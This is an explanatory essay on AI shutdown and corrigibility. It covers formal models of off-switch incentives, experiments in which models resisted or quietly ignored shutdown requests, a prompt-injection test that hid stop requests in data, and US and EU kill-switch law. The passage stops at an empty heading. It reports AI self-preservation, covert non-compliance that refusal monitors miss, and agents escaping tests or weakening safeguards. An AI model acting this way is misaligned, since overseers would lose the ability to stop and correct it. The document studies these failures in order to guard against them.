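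They thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its makers and then rely on barriers to contain it, because a capable agent may find a way out that its makers missed.

In their model, a utility function represents the agent's goals by giving each outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number. Programmers write one function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and the button switches the agent between them. The difficulty is choosing how much a shutdown should be worth.

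Suppose an agent values a night's work at 10 and a shutdown at 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 6. If it can reduce the chance of a press to 10% by giving up 1 unit of work, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it blocks the button. If it values a shutdown at 20 instead, it expects 15 from leaving the button alone. If it can raise the chance of a press to 90% by giving up 1 unit of work, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so it triggers the button. If this second agent could not reach the button, it might do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

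Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of penalizing the agent for deception or for tampering with the button, because the agent would still gain from influencing its programmers and would look for methods that the definition of "deception" did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

### Making the agent indifferent

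In the example, the agent would leave the button alone if a shutdown were worth exactly 10, but the value of its work changes as the night goes on. Utility indifference, a method devised by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two sides equal by adding a correction to the value of a shutdown. After the agent takes an action *a*, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[normal utility | button not pressed, *a*] − E[shutdown utility | button pressed, *a*],

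where E means the expected value. The correction pays the agent what it would have expected from carrying on and takes away what it expects from the shutdown itself. With work worth 10 and a shutdown worth 2, the correction is 8, so the agent gets 10 either way. If it gives up 1 unit of work to influence the button, it gets 9 either way. It therefore has no reason to pay for blocking the button, triggering it or persuading the person in charge of it.

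This works in simple cases, but the method does not make the agent protect the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as one of the method's aims that the AI should want to keep the button working even if it can modify itself, but Soares and colleagues proved that their version does not achieve this. If the database agent writes a helper program, it will not spend even a second making the helper obey the stop command. A helper that ignores the command makes a shutdown worse, but the correction fully compensates the agent for that.

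The other failure is that the agent can use the button to escape bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which raises the expected value of "not pressed" to 10. The correction gives the agent that same value when the arm presses the button, so the agent gets 10 either way and builds the arm. The database agent might similarly arrange for a supervisor to stop it whenever its results look bad.

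Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might solve the coin problem, but they considered the helper problem harder. Armstrong's own version avoids it, but makes agents act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. Soares and colleagues also noted that "shutting down" is hard to define for an agent operating heavy machinery, since an abrupt halt might endanger people nearby. They used these functions to study the incentives and did not expect anyone to install them in a real agent.

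### The off-switch game

An agent might welcome correction if it knew it could be wrong about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Switching off has a payoff of 0.

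Suppose the database agent is considering a bulk merge that it believes is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The overseer may stop a good merge or allow a bad one.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) | 7 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Defer to an overseer who errs 10% of the time | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−20) | 7.9 |
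| Defer to an overseer who errs 20% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) | 6.8 |

The agent defers to a perfect overseer because that overseer stops only harmful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human never leaves the robot worse off, and leaves it strictly better off if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the overseer errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, while bypassing the overseer is worth 7. The agent therefore prefers to bypass the overseer when *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, so it defers at an error rate of 10% but not at 20%.

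The more confident the agent is that the merge is safe, the lower the overseer's error rate must be for the agent to defer. If the agent thinks the merge has only a 1% chance of doing harm, acting is worth 9.7, and it defers only to an overseer who errs less than 2% of the time. If it thinks the chance is 20%, it defers to one who errs up to 33% of the time.

In this example, the agent has less reason to defer to an overcautious overseer than to a permissive one. Acting alone is worth 7. If the overseer stops every bad merge but also a quarter of the good ones, deferring is worth only 6.75, so the agent bypasses the overseer. If the overseer approves everything, deferring is also worth 7, so the agent gains nothing by bypassing the overseer, but the company gets no protection.

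An agent can be right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. But a company's agent would itself estimate both the risk of its action and the reliability of its overseer, and if it overestimates its own judgement, it will ignore competent staff too.

Designers could make the agent less certain, but an agent that greatly doubts its own judgement is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to cover any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

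Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty does not help if the programmers make a mistake in how the agent resolves it. For example, programmers might tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot learns about human wishes only from the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

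One response is to give deference more weight than the task, so that deferring no longer depends on the overseer's accuracy. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the agent five separate scores, in descending order of weight, for deferring, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Waiting for the human scores +1 on deference, and acting alone scores −1. If deference has a weight of 100 and the task a weight of 1, and the other three scores are ignored, waiting for the overseer who errs 20% of the time totals 100 for deference plus 6.8 for the task, or 106.8. Bypassing them totals −100 + 7 = −93.

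Nayebi proved that an agent whose scores are suitably weighted defers even to fallible people, but it will also obey a mistaken order to stop. Its obedience helps people only if they are vigilant enough to stop harmful actions. If training teaches the agent these scores imperfectly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. No general test can decide whether an agent will remain corrigible after an attacker has modified it, for the same reason that nobody can write a perfect harm detector, though it is possible to check over a limited number of steps.

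### Learning as if interruptions never happened

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid being stopped even if nobody gave it a reason to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot's average reward for working outside falls to 0.5 at most, so it learns to stay inside, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

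Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. Whether the robot then learns the wrong lesson depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods estimate the value *Q* of taking an action in a given state. After receiving a reward *r* and reaching a new state *s*′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

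- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest *Q* of any action available in *s*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the *Q* of the action the robot actually takes in *s*′)

The factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose the best next action is worth 1, but half the time a person forces the robot to take an action worth 0. Q-learning always uses 1, so interruptions do not affect what it learns. Sarsa uses the average, 0.5, so it learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong corrected Sarsa by making it use the value of the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. Their proofs also require that interruption commands sometimes fail early in training and become fully reliable only in the long run, so that the robot has enough uninterrupted time to explore.

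The main objection is that this result may not cover the agents companies now use. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. A language model can also learn about shutdown from its training text, even if no one has interrupted it.

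Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an idealised agent, able to learn any predictable environment that a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. Intelligence alone therefore does not force an agent to resist shutdown, but nobody can build that agent, and the proof is about its average behaviour over unlimited time.

A further problem arises when several agents learn together, because interrupting one changes what the others experience. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues (2017) found conditions that are enough for safe interruptibility when agents learn about one another's actions, but not when each learns independently. Independent agents also need to detect interruptions and leave the affected experience out of their training.

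An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it again also does not prepare for interruptions. A company that shuts its agent down at two o'clock every morning wants the agent to finish or save its work first. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions like this might require a completely different solution.

### No preference about how long to run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, which would remove their interest in when they stop. The database agent would prefer a full night with 110 good merges to one with 100, but would have no preference between either and stopping at midnight after 50.

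Having no preference between two outcomes is different from considering them equally good. If the agent considered stopping at midnight exactly as good as a night with 100 merges, and exactly as good as a night with 110, it would have to consider 100 and 110 merges equally good. It would then have no reason to work well. People often have gaps in their preferences. Someone who cannot choose between two careers will probably still be undecided if one offers $100 more. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

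*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, explains how an agent might exploit a gap. The agent could cause a stop on some nights when it would have made 100 merges, and prevent a stop on equally many nights when it could then make 110. The number of stops would stay the same and the agent would make more merges on the nights it isn't stopped, so its preferences give it no reason to reject the plan. But the agent would be choosing which nights it stops, and the company wants to make that choice.

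Thornley replied in the discussion below the post that a further rule would prevent this: the agent must reject an option if another is at least as good for every possible stopping time and better for at least one. Suppose a day's work earns the agent 10 points, and blocking the stop command loses it 1 point but raises the chance of a second day from 50% to 90%. If the agent blocks the command, it earns 9 points instead of 10 if it stops after one day, and 19 instead of 20 if it stops after two, so the rule makes it reject blocking.

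| | Value if it stops after one day | Value if it stops after two days | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the command alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Block the command | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An ordinary agent compares 15 with 18 and blocks the command. Thornley's agent compares 10 with 9 and 20 with 19, and leaves the command alone. Thornley expects resistance to use at least some time or computing power, in which case the rule excludes resistance. The rule offers no protection if resistance requires no resources.

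*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that reduces an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent learns to pick lengths at random while still doing well within each length. In small simulated worlds where agents collect coins, the trained agents did both almost as well as possible.

The main objection is that training an agent to be neutral makes it less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a longer run often allows more useful work. In one example, an agent has time for two moves but can get three more by pressing a button that delays its shutdown. Suppose the short run collects one coin and the long run 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run, while a neutral one takes it only half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Thorstad calls such a loss a "safety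 tax", and it has no upper limit because the long run could be worth any amount.

Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know about this loss and may be accepting it in exchange for safe shutdown. The tradeoff seems reasonable for the company with the database agent, because staff decide how long the agent runs and do not want it to extend its own time. The loss would matter more for a space probe that has to keep itself working for years without help.

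### An agent that wants to be stopped

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, March 2026) suggests giving the AI the opposite motive, with shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its secondary goal. The AI would do the work as long as it could not shut itself down. If it became dangerously capable, it would be able to reach its off switch and would use it.

Conitzer imagines two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one, and the off switch is just outside it. Designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI escape it, and the outer one as strong as they can. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If the AI gained unrestricted internet access, it would go to that page before anything else.

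Goldstein and Robinson had made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) and compared it to a tripwire. An AI may try to hide the signs of danger that ordinary tripwires detect, but a shutdown-seeking AI would want to set off the alarm. However, if it can easily reach the shutdown switch, it will shut itself down without doing any work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that simply seeks shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful.

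The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent may manipulate people into pressing the button if it values shutdown too highly. Companies usually stop an agent because it is doing damage, so if the database agent wants to be stopped and cannot reach the switch, its quickest option might be to delete customer records.

Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it seems, because an AI with its own off switch can press it directly. Conitzer adds that an AI able to manipulate people should already have been able to leave the inner sandbox, perhaps by solving puzzles about how people think that are easier than manipulating anyone. Both replies depend on the designers correctly predicting which abilities the AI will develop first. If it learned to frighten a supervisor before it could solve the puzzles, it would have a reason to frighten one.

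An AI that wants the override pressed is using the channel as intended if it leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch that its designers put there for it. If it threatens or harms people so that they will stop it, it is exploiting the channel, even though the resulting override restricts it, and the damage happens before the stop. Operators would also have to choose between rewarding the threat by stopping the AI and leaving a harmful AI running.

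Conitzer lists the conditions that must hold for the plan to guarantee safety. Every dangerous ability must be preceded by a weaker one that is enough for the AI to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI at that intermediate level, and it must press the switch immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a developer who loses a profitable system has a strong incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system. A company might also rely on an AI for years before the AI suddenly finds the way out and leaves the company without a service it needs. Conitzer presents the design as an addition to other safeguards.

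### What developers train for

Developers rely mainly on training models to follow written descriptions of good conduct. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to give a very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object openly and refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because training may have given Claude mistaken values that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals in themselves.

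Anthropic's approach resembles Nayebi's ranking, expressed in words instead of weights. It differs from the off-switch game, in which a sufficiently confident agent bypasses its overseer. Thorstad gives a reason to think such training can work. An agent could prefer to keep running and still stop on request, just as a dog may want to eat something disgusting but drop it when told to because it also cares about doing what its owner asks.

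These documents describe what developers aim for, but training does not guarantee it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its deployed agents weakened safeguards without evident hostile intent.

### How often models stop when asked

Early experiments gave mixed evidence. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance, and notes that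 none of the tasks involved serious harm.

In a larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted clear shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm who had sent it. Over 63,000 trials, models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during software repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on command-line tasks.

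Unclear instructions cannot explain all of these failures. In the developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task mattered more or that they had nearly finished. When the request said the computing budget was almost used up, one model took this as a reason to work faster. In the other two settings, most non-compliant responses continued the task without openly refusing, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

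The signature check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without it. In some of these, they hid a shutdown request in a file or database result that the agent was reading, as an attacker might. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Direct requests not followed, without check | Direct requests not followed, with check | Planted requests obeyed, without check |
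|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

When models had no way to check whether a request was real, those that ignored direct requests most often were generally the hardest to fool with a planted one. The trade-off between lockout and misuse therefore also applies to the agent's own judgement. An agent that obeys every message saying "stop" lets strangers shut it down, while a suspicious agent may ignore its owner. The company should therefore let the agent check the signature on a stop command, as well as enforcing the command at the gateway.

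These trials measured whether a model would stop, not whether it would attack a stop command it could reach. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise a trial as a test if it was based on real developer conversations, so the results of those trials are more informative about everyday use.

A cooperative agent still gives the company extra protection. If the gateway fails to enforce 1% of stop commands and the agent ignores 1%, both would fail on only 1 in 10,000 commands, provided the failures are independent. They would not be independent if the agent wanted to keep running, because it could wait until the gateway was down to ignore a command.

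## Who may use the override, and who checks them?

Even if an agent obeys every genuine stop command, someone must decide who may give one. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from customers worldwide. No public rule set out when the government could issue such an order, how long it could last or who would review it. Congress is now considering a bill that would settle some of these questions.

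### The June 2026 order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

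The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 carry out forbidden cybersecurity tasks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

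The legal website Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The dispute also ended in private. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5.

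Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export-control law, which covers technology as well as goods. Under this law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department can also impose an immediate licence requirement on a company by private letter, without public consultation. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented.

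The law fits an online AI service poorly. It most clearly covers a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but these stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the fault. The law might also cover dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but a ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter did not mention particular answers and required a licence for the models themselves.

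Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch AI models on and off, Congress must provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

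Favouritism was a reasonable worry in this case. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove the order was a punishment, but the government's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel.

The order also conflicted with the government's stated policy. Ten days earlier, President Trump had asked agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out mandatory licences. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that ruling out licences means nothing if the government can severely restrict a model after its release.

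### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would explicitly authorize the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its agency CISA, to order shutdowns. The bill applies to companies that run an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The department would update these definitions every year. The company with the database agent would probably be too small for the bill to apply, but the developer of its model might be large enough.

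Each covered company would have to maintain the ability to:

1. stop the system's inference, the process by which a trained model produces its answers
2. end users' access to the system
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers a risk
4. shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider requiring milder measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the system down, limit its computing power, disable one of its capabilities or suspend it. The company might also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. But the department would only have to consider these measures, so the final rules might not require any of them.

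The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
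- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

The definition of loss of control sets no minimum amount of damage, so on a literal reading it might cover an agent that deleted one customer's database against instructions. The main limit on the government's response would then be the requirement that its order be proportionate.

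The exemption for testing could be too broad. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent in an internal test had broken into another company's systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover that incident, since it began in a test with an unreleased model. The department could reply that the test ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, as occurring in a "controlled environment". But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

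A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check the company's compliance, by inspection if necessary. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the fault and lets the company restore a model that the government stopped by mistake. But a dangerous model then still exists, so the company has to protect the stored copy from thieves and other AI systems.

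A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The order would stay in force during that time, and the department would have five days to answer. If it did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of its issue. The department would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

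The bill also does not say when an order ends. The Atlantic Council proposes that the government send Congress a written finding of broad, continuing harm within 48 hours, and that an order expire after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence. This would have prevented the June order from remaining in force indefinitely while the two sides negotiated. But when an order expires, the model can run again, so expiry works as a releasing override that nobody has to approve. A missed deadline could put a dangerous model back in service. A safer rule would end the government's order after 30 days but still require someone to confirm the fault is gone before the company restarts the model.

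Companies could pay up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a developer that earns $500 million a year from its model, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. A developer that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could earn more by paying the penalty than by obeying the order. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which such a company would find harder to ignore. The bill excuses technical defects, possibly including a shutdown mechanism that does not work, if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them.

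### What the bill leaves open

The bill does not specify how a company should check that a shutdown order is genuine, or require it to keep the shutdown mechanism out of the AI's reach. It treats interference with a shutdown as a reason to issue an order, but after such interference the mechanism for carrying out the order may no longer work. Critics who compare the bill with the Clipper chip, as the CyberScoop article does, therefore have a point about security, although the department could cover both problems in its detailed rules. The mandatory rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and the department's voluntary standards for shutting systems down would be due after 180.

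In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its sponsors are Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce it again, but by then Lieu will be one of the leaders of a Democratic House.

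The sponsors argue that powerful AI systems may behave dangerously or resist people who try to stop them. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu adds that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut them down. By August, Lieu said the bill had become urgent because AI models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The June order strengthens the argument about process because it showed that the government will stop a model under existing law, and the bill would at least add a list of triggers and a right of appeal.

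Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The bill is clearest about who, because it names the officials who would decide. It does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference, and "loss of control" could cover anything from a minor fault to a catastrophe.

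### Stop buttons under EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the override for "high-risk" AI systems to the people who supervise them in everyday use. High-risk systems include those that help to select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Supervisors must be able to ignore, override or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

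Under the EU AI Act, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system must make human supervision possible, and the organisation that uses it must appoint supervisors with the training and authority to act. Article 14 also requires measures to make these supervisors aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much. If a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

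Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behavior, and it mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. It does not specifically require protecting the stop button from the AI itself.

The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the law does not require companies to install stop buttons.

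The EU and US approaches could work together. A hospital supervisor can stop one faulty system without waiting for a government, but may not know that the same model is failing in other hospitals. An agency that receives reports from all of them could recognise the pattern.

### When an insider misuses the override

On 2 November 2017, a customer-support worker at Twitter deactivated President Trump's account on their last day in the job. Twitter restored it after 11 minutes. The worker had permission to close accounts, and apparently the system did not require a second person to approve closing a head of state's account.

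An insider can also change how an AI behaves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed its usual review. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock. People noticed this change because Grok behaved strangely, but if an insider had quietly switched off one safeguard, the change might have lasted much longer.

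The company with the database agent should require several approvals to lift a safeguard, log every override, and cancel an employee's access before telling them that they have lost their job. These measures work less well against senior people. A chief executive can pressure or dismiss the approvers, and a minister can replace an agency's director. The reviewer therefore needs a secure job and direct access to the records, and should not work for the executive who used the override.

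### Governments with different aims

Most leading AI developers are in the United States, so a US order can stop a service that people in other countries depend on. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article for British businesses, complains that the June order cut off the UK without warning. A few days before the order, the EU had proposed measures meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

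*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives an earlier example. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who then reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. The company later corrected this, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. Europe has also used similar power. According to Lawfare, the law professor Theodore Christakis has described how EU rules had the effect of cutting off Microsoft's services to Nayara, an Indian energy company.

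The EU's proposals would sort cloud and AI services into four levels, and public bodies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. At the highest level, no country outside the EU could interfere with the supplier. Chavez doubts that European ownership would achieve this, because a European service may still run on American chips, software or models. Chavez would prefer the United States to commit by law to cutting off an ally only for listed reasons, such as the theft of model weights. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, state its legal authority and choose the narrowest measure that works.

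Chavez notes that such promises are weaker than the power they limit. The power comes from permanent laws, while a new president can cancel an executive order on the first day in office. The United States gave a firmer assurance about GPS. In 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites that could not degrade it. Removing the ability works for GPS, but doing the same for AI would also remove the means of stopping a dangerous model.

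Two governments might also give a developer opposite orders. If any country could stop a model worldwide, the most cautious or hostile one would decide for everybody. One solution is to let each government stop the service only on its own territory. A developer can do this only if it can tell where its users are, and the June order caused a worldwide outage because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. Territorial limits also offer little protection if the model is attacking computers in other countries, and the government of the country hosting its servers would then have to act.

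### Forged orders

In 2021 hackers posing as police officers obtained customers' addresses, phone numbers and other data from Apple and Meta. Bloomberg reported the following year that they had forged emergency requests, which police send when someone's life may be in danger. Such requests do not need a court order, and companies try to answer them quickly. The hackers sent some of the forgeries from real police email accounts that they had broken into.

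An emergency order to shut down an AI would create the same pressure. A business rival or a hostile state might forge one, and so might an AI that wanted to shut down the system that monitors it. An AI could also pose as the operator and announce that the government had lifted a genuine order.

A developer and an agency could make forgery harder with a procedure like this:

1. They exchange public keys in person before any emergency and keep a printed list of telephone numbers.
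2. The agency signs each order digitally. The order specifies the model, the action required, the start and end times and a serial number.
3. A computer that the model cannot reach checks the signature and rejects any serial number it has seen before.
4. An employee confirms the order by calling a number on the printed list.
5. The developer issues the stop command with its own key.

Because of the final step, someone who stole the agency's key could send a convincing order but could not operate the developer's computers directly. The agency could also publish each serial number, so a forger would have to alter a public record too. If the details had to stay secret at first, the agency could publish them later. The drawback of this arrangement is that the developer can refuse or delay an order.

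The developer also needs to decide whether to stop the model while it checks an order. Let *p* be the probability that the order is genuine. Let *C* be the cost of stopping the model needlessly during the check and *D* the damage from ignoring a genuine order for the same time. Stopping first is better if *pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

Suppose the check takes an hour, a needless stop costs $2 million and ignoring a genuine order causes $50 million in damage. The developer should stop the model before the check finishes if it thinks there is more than a 4% chance the order is genuine. For an order to restart the model, the costs are reversed, so the developer should wait for the check unless it is more than 96% sure the order is genuine. An attacker could still keep the model offline by sending one forged stop order after another, so the check needs to be fast.

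### When nobody dares to stop the system

The same formula shows why a person with a working stop command may not use it. Now let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If hospitals and banks come to depend on the model, stopping it for an hour might cost $200 million instead of $2 million. With *D* still at $50 million, the person in charge should stop it only if they are at least 80% sure the danger is real, and they are unlikely to be that sure early in an emergency.

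Personal incentives make the delay worse. A manager who stops the model needlessly will be blamed for a visible outage, but nobody can be certain that a justified stop prevented a disaster. Governments have similar incentives. In June, Rozenshtein observed that the US government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry, which was a reason to lift the order whether or not the fault was gone.

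An AI could therefore become very hard to stop without touching its stop command. This could happen without any plan by the AI, since staff naturally give more work to a system that does it well. The company with the database agent might let the agent answer customers, then schedule deliveries, then pay suppliers. The company should regularly estimate what a day without the agent would cost. If the estimate keeps rising, the stop command is becoming less useful, even if it passes every test.

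### Fallbacks that make stopping affordable

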